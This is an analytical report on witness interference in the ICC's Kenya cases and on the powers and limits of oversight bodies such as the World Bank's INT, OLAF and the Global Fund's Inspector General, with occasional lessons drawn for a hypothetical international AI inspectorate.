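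Relocation makes a witness harder to attack, but people can still reach the witness by phone. P-0613 received calls from people she knew and text messages from unknown numbers. P-0516 urged her to "come back", which suggests that she had moved away, although the public version of the ICC decision does not disclose where she lived. One man told her that he had benefited from "leaving the program", which the judge took to mean withdrawing as a witness.

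A new telephone number would have stopped strangers from reaching the witness, but not other witnesses she trusted enough to give it to. The Court could have forbidden all contact between witnesses, but that would have cut frightened people off from the few friends who understood their situation.

Relatives were another way to reach witnesses. In 2015 the trial judges acknowledged the concern that families had pressed some witnesses to stop cooperating. A court can move a witness's spouse and children, but it can hardly move their parents, cousins and neighbours as well. A relocated witness may also have lost a job, a farm and most of their social life, and might accept €45,000 to go home even if nobody threatened them.

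### The appeal ruling on recanted statements

On 27 November 2013, 11 weeks after Ruto's trial opened, the Court's member states changed its rules on witness statements. Under the old rule, judges could accept an earlier statement only if both sides had been able to question the witness when it was recorded, or if the witness came to court, did not object and was available for questioning. The new rule also allowed earlier statements from witnesses who had become unavailable or had changed their evidence because of interference.

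In August 2015 the trial judges used the new rule to admit five witnesses' statements. They found it more likely than not that interference had occurred and saw signs of "an attempt to methodically target witnesses", according to Capital FM (2015).

On 12 February 2016 the appeals judges unanimously reversed this decision. Their judgment, the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. William Samoei Ruto and Joshua Arap Sang* (2016), relied on a provision of the Rome Statute that forbids applying a rule change retroactively to an accused person's detriment. Ruto and Sang had gone to trial under the old rule, which would have excluded the five statements.

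The prosecution argued that the defence had been able to question the witnesses who recanted in court. The appeals judges replied that this was not meaningful cross-examination. If a witness tells investigators that he attended a meeting at which Ruto planned attacks, then testifies that no such meeting took place, Ruto's lawyers have no reason to bring up the original accusation just to attack it. If the judges then accept the first statement as true, they rely on an accusation the defence never had a proper chance to test.

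Kenya and the African Union had also said that Court officials promised not to apply the new rule to the Kenyan cases. The appeals judges did not need such a promise to reach their decision, which left the new rule available for trials that began after the change.

The ruling protected the accused from untested evidence, but it meant that a bribe could remove a witness's account from the case. Prosecutors might have avoided this problem by recording important witnesses early, with the defence present to question them. Even the old rule allowed judges to use such recordings if the witness later disappeared. However, the defence learns who the witness is much sooner this way, so the Court would have to arrange protection first. An AI inspectorate that expected a government to pressure engineers would face the same choice.

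### The end of the Ruto trial

After prosecutors presented their case, the defence asked the judges to acquit both men without hearing defence evidence. Ruto's lawyers argued that prosecutors had failed to link him to the crimes or to the people who committed them. Sang's lawyers said that the original case had collapsed and that prosecutors had replaced it with a much weaker one.

On 5 April 2016 the judges ended the trial by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

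Judge Robert Fremr thought the evidence was too weak for any reasonable court to convict. Prosecutors had alleged that Ruto led a "Network" that planned to drive Kikuyu and other supposed government supporters out of the Rift Valley. Fremr found no evidence of central planning, although he accepted that people might have organised attacks locally. He was struck that prosecutors produced no recording or press report of the speeches in which Ruto allegedly called for violence, even though journalists had covered the election rallies closely. They also had no recording of the broadcasts for which they had charged Sang.

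Some of the gaps came directly from the loss of witnesses. Prosecutors said the Network ran tribunals to punish men who would not fight, but that claim rested entirely on people who had recanted. The main witness on Sang's alleged coded messages also disowned his statement.

Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji agreed that the case was weak, but he could not tell whether better evidence had never existed or interference had kept it out of court. The trial judges had found improper interference with at least four witnesses. He wanted to declare a mistrial because an acquittal would reward the people responsible and encourage others to copy them.

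He also blamed Kenya's government and parliament. In September 2013 parliament had voted in favour of leaving the Court, and the government had asked the UN Security Council to suspend the proceedings. These steps may have been lawful, but he thought they were likely to intimidate witnesses, whether or not anyone intended this.

The third judge, Olga Herrera Carbuccia, dissented. She did not think the prosecution's case had broken down, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *William Ruto and Joshua Sang*.

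The majority compromised by dropping the charges without acquitting Ruto and Sang, which left prosecutors free to try again. Fremr would have preferred an acquittal, but he accepted this outcome because the two men had benefited from interference, even though nobody had shown their involvement in it. The compromise seems a reasonable answer to interference, but it left two men who had answered the charges in court without a verdict. A new trial now looks very unlikely. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reports that the prosecutor's office announced the end of its Kenya investigation in November 2023.

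### The prosecutions for interference

The Court issued arrest warrants for three Kenyans suspected of corrupting witnesses. The first, in 2013, was for Walter Barasa, a journalist. Prosecutors alleged that he had offered two witnesses between 1 million and 1.5 million shillings to withdraw from the case against Ruto, according to Capital FM (2013). A witness denied this and described Barasa as a friend who became involved with the ICC at the witness's request, to give investigators information.

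In March 2015 the Court issued warrants for Gicheru and Philip Bett. In an annex to their closing arguments (ICC, 2023), prosecutors named Gicheru as one of the scheme's managers and Bett and Barasa as go-betweens who dealt with witnesses.

Only Gicheru came before the Court, after surrendering to the Dutch authorities in November 2020, more than five years after the warrant. In the *Prosecution's Closing Brief* (2022), the ICC Office of the Prosecutor accused him of corrupting eight witnesses or potential witnesses for Ruto's benefit. His lawyers had argued that much of the evidence was hearsay from unreliable people, and he chose not to testify. He died in September 2022, before the judges gave a verdict.

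P-0397 said Gicheru had told him that Ruto authorised the payments. No court has tested this second-hand account in a judgment. In the ICC's 2016 decision, Eboe-Osuji noted that there was no evidence that Ruto or Sang had instructed or encouraged anyone to interfere with witnesses. The Court never charged either man with witness interference.

The Court was still looking for two Kenyans in December 2025, according to allAfrica. If convicted, they would face at most five years in prison, far less than the maximum for the crimes in the main trial. Someone who expected their government to protect them from arrest had little reason to fear the Court.

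### Interference, obstruction or a weak case

There are three main explanations for the collapse of the Kenya cases.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Witness interference | Findings on at least four witnesses in Ruto's trial; bank records of deposits | Why prosecutors had so little besides witnesses |
| State obstruction | The finding that Kenya failed to cooperate | Whether the missing records would have incriminated Kenyatta |
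| Weak investigation | Fremr's review of the evidence; the 2019 expert review | What witnesses would have said without pressure |

Human Rights Watch (2016) described the witness interference in Ruto's case as systematic. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative (2016), ICC judges have recognised that interference may have occurred in nearly every ICC case that reached trial.

The defence could answer that some witnesses recanted because their first statements were false. P-0637 told the judges that three people from an unidentified organisation had promised him large sums to testify against Ruto and told him what to say. This resembles the suspected coaching in the Lubanga case. But a witness bribed to withdraw might tell the same story, so a recantation alone does not show which statement was false. Payment records and messages are better evidence because they can show who approached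 the witness and when.

Bensouda commissioned three outside experts to find out what her own office had done wrong, and published a summary of their report on 26 November 2019. The Star (2019) lists the three factors they considered most important: Moreno Ocampo's autocratic leadership, slow decision-making concentrated at the top, and staffing practices. The experts said he taught the office that it "must save the cases, regardless of the evidentiary insufficiencies", and that disagreement was disloyal. International Justice Monitor's *Experts Say OTP Did Not Follow the Evidence in Collapsed Kenya Cases* (2019) calls their conclusions very unfavourable to the office.

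If staff were afraid to point out gaps in the evidence, that would help explain how a case without recordings reached trial. But the experts' emphasis on internal faults partly reflects their task. Bensouda said in *Statement of the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, on external expert review* that the review was meant to assess the office itself, and that tampering and a lack of cooperation had also contributed to the outcome. She added that the office had made most of the recommended changes before it received the report.

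Moreno Ocampo accused the experts of covering up witness tampering and of condemning him without a hearing, according to Makokha (2019), in *Experts throw Ocampo under the bus for collapse of Kenya cases*. Tollo (2019), in *Cover-up fears in the collapse of Kenya ICC cases*, reported that the experts had not interviewed several important participants. These complaints are hard to judge because Bensouda released only a five-page summary of the experts' report, more than 21 months after she received it. The Government of Kenya had an obvious interest in blaming the prosecutors, but its call for the full text was reasonable.

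The three explanations can all be true, because a case with little evidence is much easier to destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that prosecutors must prove five facts with one witness for each, and that each witness has a 20% chance of withdrawing. The chance that all five testify is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With two witnesses per fact, the chance that at least one remains for every fact is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. This assumes that witnesses withdraw independently, but in Kenya some witnesses recruited others. Documents and recordings would therefore have been a better safeguard than more witnesses from the same circle.

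Fremr's point about the missing recordings is the strongest evidence of a weak investigation in Ruto's case, because people who bribed witnesses in 2013 could not have stopped journalists from recording rallies in 2007. In Kenyatta's case it is harder to separate the effects of interference from those of a weak investigation, because from April 2013 he led the government that failed to hand over the records. The interference does not prove that either man was guilty, since supporters may bribe witnesses on behalf of someone they believe to be innocent.

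## Dependence on states to follow up reports

When Kenya failed to give ICC prosecutors the records they wanted, the judges could do little except report the failure to the Court's member states. By contrast, a road builder that hid its accounts from the World Bank would risk losing access to every contract the Bank finances. The Bank can impose that penalty without any government's help because the builder accepted the Bank's rules by bidding.

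All five bodies can do some things without a government's help, but their powers run out at different points.

| Body | What it can do alone | Basis | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT | Audit firms on Bank-financed projects and seek their debarment | Contracts | Officials who took bribes; firms that don't need Bank work |
| Global Fund | Examine grant records, suspend grants and demand money back | Grant agreements | Recipients that refuse to repay; programmes that patients depend on |
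| OIOS | Question UN staff and read UN records | Staff rules | Former staff, outsiders and criminal penalties |
| OLAF | Search EU offices and inspect firms that let it in | EU law and funding terms | Firms that refuse entry; prosecution; recovery of money |
| ICC Prosecutor | Interview willing witnesses and ask judges for arrest warrants | Rome Statute | Searches, state records and arrests |

### Contracts, grants and jobs

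The World Bank secures its inspection rights before it lends. *Bidder Beware*, by the law firm Noerr, explains that the loan agreement includes the Bank's procurement rules, which require an audit clause in every contract paid for with the loan. The borrowing government therefore consents when it signs the agreement, and INT does not have to ask it again for each inquiry.

The version of the clause in Law Insider's *Right to Inspect/Audit* covers bidders, suppliers and contractors, and their subcontractors and agents. All of them must let the Bank inspect records about the bid and the work, and let its auditors examine their accounts. Including bidders is sensible because some of the losing firms in a rigged tender may have agreed to lose.

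Covington's *Practical Tips for Responding to a World Bank Investigation* (2020) says a company often first hears from INT through a letter invoking these rights, and warns firms never to treat such a letter as routine. Investigators may then visit, review files and take away copies or hardware, but they have no police powers and can't make an employee talk on the spot. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises local staff to reply politely that they will give an interview later, with the company's lawyer present. An employee who had secretly reported the firm to INT might then have to answer INT's questions in front of that lawyer.

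The main pressure on a firm to cooperate is the rule against obstruction. The World Bank's *WB Anti Corruption Guidelines* (2025) define obstruction to include destroying evidence, lying to investigators, deliberately impeding an audit, and threatening or harassing people to stop them from disclosing what they know. The Bank can therefore punish a contractor for intimidating its own employee, whereas the UN's retaliation policy offers a supplier's employee no remedy. The rule applies less clearly if the firm dismisses the employee after INT has the information, because the dismissal may be revenge rather than an attempt to silence anyone. The rule also does not compensate the employee.

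Mayer Brown reports that obstruction featured in 33% of the matters before the Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment in the year to June 2025. This could mean that many firms still think hiding evidence is worth the risk, or that INT often adds the charge because it is easier to prove than a bribe.

In the same year the Bank temporarily suspended 16 firms and two individuals. Of the 15 accused parties whose deadline to appeal passed, 12 had not appealed. The Bank also recognised 20 debarments by other development banks and notified those banks of 26 of its own. The Bank can also sanction state-owned companies. In June 2025 it released one, a highway company in East Asia and the Pacific, from a sanction that had lasted more than a decade, after the company overhauled its compliance programme.

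Debarment has much less effect on a firm that can find enough work elsewhere, and almost none on an official who took the bribe, since officials don't bid for contracts. To punish the official, the Bank needs a national prosecutor or the official's employer.

The Global Fund's power over grant recipients is similar, but using it can hurt patients. Its *Office of the Inspector General 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a recipient in Tanzania that misrepresented how it had chosen a partner organisation for a contract worth more than $4 million. The partner had received low scores, and the recipient had concealed conflicts of interest. Some activities paused as a result, and another organisation took over essential community services. Stopping payments to a clinic can interrupt patients' HIV treatment, which is more serious than delaying a road. A health ministry that misuses a grant may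 therefore expect the Fund to hesitate before cutting it off.

In 2025 the Inspector General's investigations identified $17.2 million in spending that broke the Fund's rules. The office says the Secretariat has effective mechanisms for recovering such money, but the Secretariat has been slow with other follow-up. In the three years to December 2025, it completed on time only 20% of the corrective actions it had agreed with the Inspector General, against a target of 60%. It partly abandoned six actions from audits in Sudan, Burundi and Namibia, mainly because of insecurity, a lack of money and changes in partners' programmes.

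OIOS's authority over UN staff depends on their employment. Staff have a duty to cooperate with investigators and can face discipline if they refuse. INT has comparable authority over the Bank's own staff. In the year to June 2020, it pursued 66 cases of alleged fraud and corruption by staff and substantiated misconduct in six, according to the World Bank (2021). This authority is strong while someone wants to keep their job, but it weakens if they resign. It also does not extend to a landlord, a bank or a former colleague who holds the missing evidence.

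### Where investigators need national authorities

A firm's failure to produce records is sometimes enough for OLAF to recommend recovering funds. OLAF (2026) describes two linked companies in Norway that had claimed more than €2.9 million for EU research projects but could not show investigators adequate records of their spending. OLAF did not need to prove where the money went, because recipients must document their costs. It recommended recovering everything the companies had received, more than €2.2 million. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so missing records usually help the accused.

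Cases that cross several borders depend much more on governments. In 2025 OLAF investigated used vehicles that EU exporters had declared as bound for countries outside the EU, including Türkiye, Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova. Polish customs suspected that the vehicles were really going to Russia, in breach of sanctions. OLAF checked with the declared destinations and established that 766 vehicles had never been imported there. It then traced them to Russia, and three EU states opened criminal investigations.

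This worked because customs authorities outside the EU gave honest answers. If one of those governments had been profiting from the trade, its officials could have falsely confirmed that the vehicles had arrived. An AI inspectorate tracing a shipment of chips would have the same weakness if it relied only on the importing state's records.

The ICC needs states for searches and arrests, and a hostile state can both refuse to help and sanction the Court's officials. The United States, which is not a member of the Court, created a sanctions programme against it in February 2025. According to REDRESS's *Sanctions Mid Year Update April 2026* (2026), the US extended these sanctions in August and December 2025 to both deputy prosecutors and another four judges, because of their work on the Palestine and Afghanistan investigations. The prosecutor's office must therefore protect its own staff from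 pressure while asking witnesses to trust it.

### What became of OLAF's recommendations

OLAF can only recommend action, so each year it asks recipients what they have done about its financial recommendations. It publishes the results, along with those for its other kinds of recommendations. The table shows the recipients' progress by the end of 2025.

| What OLAF sent | Period | Number or amount | Outcome |
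|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to national judicial authorities | 2021–2025 | 145 | 73 decisions, including 27 indictments |
| Reports to EPPO | 2025 | 93 | 59% led to an EPPO investigation |
| Recommendations to recover money | 2016–2025 | €8.3 billion | €5.9 billion recovered |
| Disciplinary recommendations | 2021–2025 | 107 | Decisions in 65 cases |
| Administrative recommendations | 2021–2025 | 271 | 147 decisions; about 45% fully or partly implemented, on the decisions so far |

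National authorities had decided 73 of the 145 judicial cases and indicted someone in 27 of those 73 (37%). The final indictment rate will be 19% if none of the remaining cases leads to an indictment and 68% if all of them do, and it will probably fall well inside that range. The share of cases that end in conviction will be lower, because an indictment is only a formal accusation.

The indictment rate ranged from 100% in Croatia to 0% in several states, including Bulgaria and Czechia. Poland's rate was 70% and Italy's was 25%. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the countries' prosecutors, because most countries had only a handful of the 73 decisions made across the EU. In a country with four decisions, one more indictment would change the rate by 25 percentage points.

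Prosecutors may dismiss an OLAF case because the evidence is strong enough to reclaim a grant but too weak to convict anyone, or because the time limit for prosecution has passed. OLAF's totals do not separate these dismissals from those caused by a lack of interest. Better investigations would help if most cases failed for lack of evidence, but OLAF could do little if most failed because prosecutors had other priorities.

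EPPO has taken over much of this work, and OLAF now sends new judicial recommendations to Denmark, Hungary and Ireland, the states that have not joined EPPO. OLAF issued only 11 in 2025.

Of OLAF's 93 reports to EPPO that year, about 55 (59%) led to an investigation. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 37% indictment rate, because an investigation is a much earlier stage than an indictment. EPPO's narrow remit is a better reason to expect improvement. It deals only with crimes against the EU budget, while a national prosecutor may have to choose between pursuing a subsidy fraud and pursuing a murder.

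Administrative inquiries are still needed alongside EPPO's work. OLAF investigated the import of about 865,000 e-bikes under a false origin through the port of Piraeus. It compared documents from importers, transport companies and customs offices, and showed that the importers had evaded €322 million in duties and €171 million in VAT. It also saw signs of an organised criminal network and reported the case to EPPO, which could pursue the people involved while OLAF focused on the lost revenue.

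### Getting the money back

Recipients of OLAF's recommendations have recovered about 71% of the money it recommended they reclaim between 2016 and 2025. The amounts recommended and recovered do not match case by case, because a company may go bankrupt or win in court, or a wider audit may find more to reclaim than OLAF did.

Recovery is also slow. On average, 55% of OLAF's financial recommendations are still in progress after five years and 32% after ten. Yet 71% of the money has been recovered, so a fairly small number of large recoveries probably account for much of the total.

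The body that paid out the money is responsible for reclaiming it. The Commission seeks to recover grants it manages itself, and works with member states on programmes they run together. When customs duties are evaded, the EU can sometimes recover them from the member state's budget instead of from the importer, which gives the state's finance ministry a good reason to pursue the importer. The state faces no similar charge when a prosecutor drops one of OLAF's cases.

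Nobody has a full account of the money returned to the EU. According to OLAF, the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission develop a way to measure the overall financial impact of OLAF and EPPO investigations, including repayments after criminal convictions. In 2025, OLAF and the Commission set up a forum to discuss important recommendations that had stalled.

Like governments, the Commission and its agencies are slow to act. They received about 94% of OLAF's administrative recommendations, which ask for steps such as an extra audit or the exclusion of a company from future funding. Only about 45% of these have been implemented, even though OLAF is formally part of the Commission.

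### Criminal referrals by the World Bank and the UN

INT refers evidence to national authorities when a case may involve a crime. The World Bank's report for the year to June 2020 lists that year's referrals. Mayer Brown says INT made referrals and signed cooperation agreements with national and regional authorities in the year to June 2025, but gives no number.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether they work. If INT sent one file to each of ten countries, and three authorities acknowledged them, one investigated and none brought charges, INT could still report ten referrals, the same number as if all ten countries had convicted someone. A referral can fail even when a state takes it seriously, as Canada did in the Padma Bridge case.

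Referral also carries a risk for the source. If INT suspects a minister of taking bribes, the authority with jurisdiction may be a police force that answers to the minister's own government. INT could instead refer the company that paid the bribes to prosecutors in its home country, but the company might then be convicted while the minister stays in office.

The UN has the same problem with its own personnel. It can dismiss an official but cannot imprison one. The Secretary-General can waive the official's immunity and pass the allegations to a state, often the official's own, which then decides whether to prosecute. That state may be far from the witnesses, and its law may not cover crimes committed abroad. Soldiers on UN peacekeeping missions normally remain under the criminal jurisdiction of the country that sent them, so a victim's complaint goes to that country's army or courts.

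These referrals could be compared with OLAF's only if the World Bank and the UN each published how many recipients replied, opened an investigation and brought charges. They could do this without naming suspects or sources. Publishing the number of replies from each state would also put some pressure on governments that never answer.

### Investigations led by the organisation concerned

Investigators sometimes hand a case to the organisation where the wrongdoing allegedly took place. The Global Fund's Inspector General did this with 18 of the 38 cases active at the end of 2025. The organisations' own oversight units led those 18 under close monitoring. The Inspector General's staff led 17 others that the office considered more serious or complex, and the remaining three came from the office's proactive work.

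The Inspector General delegates only to units that have shown they can investigate. It has practical reasons to delegate: it had 52 full-time staff for 63 budgeted posts at the end of 2025, and its 2026 budget was about 16% smaller than the year before. A local unit may also know the language, the suppliers and the accounting system, and its employer can act immediately, as happened with the rigged $3 million contract.

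These organisations substantiated eight cases in 2025. The misappropriation cases among them involved $242,057 in three countries, far less than the $17.2 million found in the Inspector General's investigations that year. The employers dismissed the staff responsible and had recovered the money or were trying to. In one case, staff of a main grant recipient had falsified documents, so these investigations can succeed even when the suspects work for the organisation in charge of the grant.

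But the public learns much less about such cases. The Inspector General closed all eight with internal briefing notes and described them in a few lines of its annual report, without naming the countries. It said the findings were minor or had already been dealt with. It also does not disclose how many investigations led by these organisations ended without a finding. That number would be useful because a unit that wanted to protect its colleagues would report finding nothing.

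Whether delegation is safe depends on who supervises the investigators. Suppose a nurse reports that the finance director of a charity's country office is forging receipts. An audit unit at the charity's headquarters abroad that reports to the board can copy the director's emails before anyone in the country office knows about the complaint. But if the only auditor works for the finance director, the director will learn of the complaint before the evidence is secured, and can destroy the receipts or try to identify the nurse.

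The danger is greatest when the allegation concerns the organisation's leaders. In the Tanzanian case, the main recipient had itself misled the Fund, so asking it to investigate would have warned the people responsible. A different problem arose in Ghana, where two organisations looked into sexual abuse allegations without telling the Fund, which kept the Inspector General from monitoring their inquiries. WADA made a similar mistake when it let Darya Pishchalnikova's email out of its control.

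INT has also passed on complaints that it did not fully investigate. According to the World Bank's archived page *External Investigations*, INT worked with the Bank's operational staff to address the problems these complaints raised. Those staff deal regularly with the government agencies running the projects. They may be able to fix a badly designed tender quickly, but they could also mention the complaint to the official who designed it.

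Two precautions would make delegation safer. The Inspector General can use its right to copy grant records before telling the organisation about the allegation, so that nobody can alter the evidence. It can also ask the source who should not see the report. The nurse would probably know that the auditor and the finance director are close friends, which an investigator in Geneva could not learn from an organisation chart. An AI inspectorate should ask the same question before letting a laboratory's compliance team investigate a report about a concealed training run.

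## The Global Fund's 2011 fraud disclosures and their consequences

In January 2011 several donors withheld money from the Global Fund after news reports of fraud in its grants. The Fund's own Inspector General, John Parsons, had found the fraud and published his findings. His office concluded that the Fund had suffered for being open, and others have often concluded the same since. That is partly true, but the donors also had good reasons to worry about how the Fund managed its money.

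### What the inquiries found and who started them

The main findings concerned Mali, Mauritania, Djibouti and Zambia. The table's figures for Mali come from the investigation report issued with the Global Fund's *Cover note for the OIG Investigations Report (GF-OIG-11-002)* (2011), and those for Mauritania come from the Global Fund's *Final Report of Investigation of Mauritania Malaria (2 & 6) and Tuberculosis* (2012). The figures for Djibouti and Zambia come from the Associated Press (AP) story that set off the scandal, which CBS News carried as *AP: Fraud Plagues Global Health Fund*.

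| Grants | What started the inquiry | Money examined | Lost or not properly accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, malaria and tuberculosis | Audits | $9.7 million | $5.2 million (53%) |
| Mauritania, HIV | Checks by an accounting firm | $6.2 million | $4.2 million (68%) |
| Mauritania, malaria and tuberculosis | The same checks | $3.5 million | $2.5 million (71%) |
| Djibouti | An audit | Over $16 million | Almost $5.3 million (about 30%) |
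| Zambia, health ministry | A whistleblower | – | $7 million claimed back |

In 2009, an auditor working for Mali's health ministry noticed a suspicious cheque. The ministry found that an accountant had been forging cheques, and it repaid $304,000. Parsons's auditors began work that October and handed the case to his investigators in February 2010. The investigators reviewed more than 50,000 pages, interviewed nearly 1,000 people and identified over 10,000 false documents. They found losses of about 17 times the amount the ministry had repaid.

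In Mauritania, the first warning of fraud came from the local fund agent, a firm the Fund hires to check spending in each country. Two of its teams had missed the fraud between 2004 and 2007, and a third reported it in 2008. One charity network had claimed payment for health sessions in different villages, using photographs of the same people standing in the same order.

Zambia is the only one of the four countries where published accounts show that an informant prompted the inquiry. According to the Global Fund's *Progress Report for January-September 2009 and 2010 Plan and Budget* (2009), a whistleblower's allegation led the national anti-corruption commission to investigate the health ministry in May 2009. Most of the reported fraud involved a pool of health money to which the Global Fund did not contribute, but one transaction took about $350,000 from a Fund grant. Parsons then began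 his own audit and investigation.

Informants also helped after inquiries had begun. In Mauritania, confidential sources made allegations against officials of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which managed the malaria and tuberculosis grants. UNDP asked for the sources' statements, but they refused to release them because they doubted that UNDP's investigators were independent. The Inspector General respected their refusal. UNDP had cited its legal immunity to deny the Inspector General access to its staff and records, which prevented an investigation of the $7.4 million that UNDP had spent directly.

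Audits were a productive but expensive way to find cases. David Garmaise, writing for Aidspan, a group that monitors the Fund, reported in *Most OIG Country Audits Result in Fraud Investigations* (2011) that field work for 16 recent audits had led to ten investigations. The Inspector General's 2010 plan put the average cost of an audit at about $256,000. At that price, 16 audits would cost roughly $410,000 per resulting investigation. Auditors also checked medicine stocks and financial controls, so not all of that money went toward finding fraud. Receiving a whistleblower's email costs almost nothing, although few emails lead to a case.

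The two methods also overlapped. Allegations were one of six factors in the office's formula for choosing countries to audit, and in the Philippines it started an audit within three weeks of allegations surfacing. Of the 40 referrals the office received in the four months to early March 2011, 12 came directly from the Fund's Secretariat and nine from local fund agents, according to *OIG Says Global Fund Is Being Unfairly Criticised* (Garmaise, 2011). People whose job was to monitor the grants therefore supplied just over half. The article does not give the origin of the other 19, some of which may have come from whistleblowers.

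### How much of the portfolio was affected

The AP story said corruption had consumed as much as two-thirds of some grants. The Fund replied that it was seeking to recover $34 million of the $13 billion it had disbursed, or about 0.3%. Neither figure is a good estimate of fraud across the portfolio. Parsons's office had examined only a small fraction of the spending, so undetected fraud could have made the true share much higher than 0.3%. But the office had deliberately audited many risky countries, so the typical grant probably lost a much smaller share to fraud than Mauritania's did.

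The AP also treated the whole loss on Mauritania's HIV grant as fraud. The final report attributed 28% of the money examined to fraud and other abuse, and most of the remaining loss to missing or inadequate documents. Missing receipts can conceal theft, but they can also result from poor filing. *OIG Report Details Extensive Fraud in Mali and Mauritania Grants* (Garmaise, 2011) gave the December 2010 estimate for Mali as 36%. The final report raised it to 53% after adding other kinds of loss and examining a slightly smaller sum.

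The Global Fund still compares the misspending it finds with its grant spending, as it did in 2011. The Inspector General's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares $3.9 million in spending that broke the rules with $15.8 billion in grant spending, and calls the level low. But the $3.9 million includes only what investigators found. Auditing a random sample of grants each year would give a much better estimate of how much spending breaks the rules.

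### The donors' reaction and the changes in leadership

Parsons had reported the main findings to the Board in December 2010, and the Fund had already suspended or ended grants in Mali. The AP story appeared on 23 January 2011. Rivers's *corruption by Global Fund grant implementers* reports that nearly 200 American media outlets and 50 elsewhere picked it up. The Global Fund (2011) answered the next day that the story contained "no new revelations". A journalist at the radio station KNKX agreed, writing in *Global Fund identifies fraud, media has learned* that they had known about the allegations for months.

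Germany put its 2011 contribution on hold. The blog post *The Unwinding of the Fund's Massive $34 Million Fraud* (Snyder, 2011) also lists Spain, Sweden and the European Union among the donors that said they would freeze payments. Sweden had already suspended its annual $85 million contribution before the AP story, which mentions the suspension.

In February the Fund said it would restructure its auditing and appoint outsiders to review its systems, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, and Michael Leavitt, a former US health secretary, led the review panel. Their September 2011 report urged the Fund to stop running its grants as an emergency response and to manage financial risk more seriously.

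Two months later the Board cancelled its next round of new grants for lack of money. In January 2012 the executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, announced his resignation after the Board decided to give day-to-day control to a general manager, the banker Gabriel Jaramillo. In November 2012 the Board dismissed Parsons, saying his performance was unsatisfactory.

### Whether donors punished openness

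In a May 2011 report to the Board, Parsons's office argued that comparable organisations worked in the same high-risk countries but "escaped scrutiny" because they published less. The office's own investigations give this some support. Witnesses in Mauritania said that the kickback scheme in the HIV grant had previously operated with another international donor's money. The headlines were about the Fund, although UNDP kept its internal audits from the Fund's investigators.

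The timing also supports the argument. Germany froze its funding after the AP story, although the facts had been public since December. An organisation that had kept its findings secret might have avoided the freeze, unless someone leaked them.

But the donors also had good reason to object to the losses themselves and to demand better controls before sending more money. Aidspan reported that five separate checks had failed to detect the fraud in Mali for six years. Investigators for the US Congress had also criticised the Fund for relying too much on grant recipients to assess their own work. Sweden, which acted before the worst publicity, gave risk management and corruption as its main concerns.

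The pressure probably helped improve the Fund. Its Board chair wrote in June 2011 that the Mali case had contributed to the largest reform of grant management in the Fund's history. Donors also came back. Germany pledged €1 billion over five years in January 2013, and that December donors promised $12 billion for 2014 to 2016, about 30% more than the Fund had secured for the previous three years. The Fund's latest fundraising round raised $12 billion of its $18 billion target, but its 2025 annual report links the current shortfall to wider pressure on aid budgets.

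The recovery shows that openness did the Fund no lasting financial harm, but the Fund had less money for new grants in the meantime. The financial crisis had also strained donors' budgets, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage resulted from the scandal.

Parsons's dismissal is weaker evidence of punishment than it may seem. It came 22 months after the AP story, and the Board gave a different reason. The Board had also supported his work before the scandal, approving the *Increase to the 2010 Budget of the Office of the Inspector General* (Global Fund, 2010) in November 2010, which raised the office's budget to $12.2 million. On the other hand, *OIG Releases Latest Progress Report* (Garmaise, 2012) reported that the office had cut the average time to release an audit report from 162 days in 2011 to 48 in 2012, though this does not settle whether Parsons performed well overall. Still,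 an official deciding whether to publish bad news could notice that both Parsons and Kazatchkine had left within two years of the story, while their successors received the benefits of reform.

Donors could have reduced the unfairness by demanding similar audits from every organisation they paid. In June 2011 UNDP's board allowed it to share internal audits with the Fund, a change UNDP was already planning to consider before the scandal. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if it published only the violations it found in countries that admitted its inspectors. Countries that refused inspections would have fewer known violations, so the inspectorate would need to publish refusals as prominently as violations.

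### How the Fund publishes investigations now

The Global Fund's Board adopted a new publication policy, *Disclosure of Reports issued by the Office of the Inspector General*, in March 2014 and amended it in November 2025. Under this policy, the Fund still publishes final investigation reports but omits the names of people and organisations, which Board members receive confidentially. The 2011 Mali report had replaced individuals' names with letters but named a supplier.

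Leaving names out of a report protects people who have not been convicted, but other charities and donors then cannot learn from it which supplier cheated. The policy partly solves this by letting the Inspector General or the Secretariat give names privately to others who need them to manage risk.

The Fund publishes an investigation report one week after the Secretariat confirms its final decisions on sanctions and contractual remedies, such as recovering money. Readers therefore learn about the fraud and the Fund's response together. This might calm donors somewhat, but in 2011 they froze payments even though the Fund had already acted in Mali. The policy sets no deadline for the Secretariat's decisions, however, so slow decisions can delay publication. In 2024, the stages after an investigation, including consultations with the Secretariat, took up 41% of the total time spent on published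 cases.

The Inspector General can also propose delaying, redacting or withholding a report if publication could expose a whistleblower or witness to retaliation. The leaders of the Board and its audit committee then decide how to handle the proposal. This exception is sensible because the details in a report can identify a source who isn't named.

### Complaints from 2020 to 2025

In July 2009, Parsons's office launched an improved hotline that took reports in 21 languages and let the office exchange messages with anonymous sources. The current channels cover only four languages, but complaints more than doubled between 2020 and 2024.

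| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 207 | 301 | 358 | 443 | 531 | 416 |

The Inspector General attributes the 22% fall in complaints in 2025 mainly to cuts in health funding and reduced contact with countries. The fall began around March. Four countries that usually send many complaints sent notably fewer. Reports from whistleblowers and the Secretariat fell, while those from organisations running grants and in-country assurance providers stayed stable. Complaints had also dipped early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

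This pattern fits the explanation, since the office paused its country audits in early 2025 and its staff met fewer people who might report something. Wrongdoing may also have fallen, because some programmes had less money to steal. But the office had warned in its 2024 report that fraud tends to thrive when funding is disrupted and oversight weakens. If it was right, complaints fell while the risk of fraud rose. Comparing complaints with spending in each country would help distinguish these explanations.

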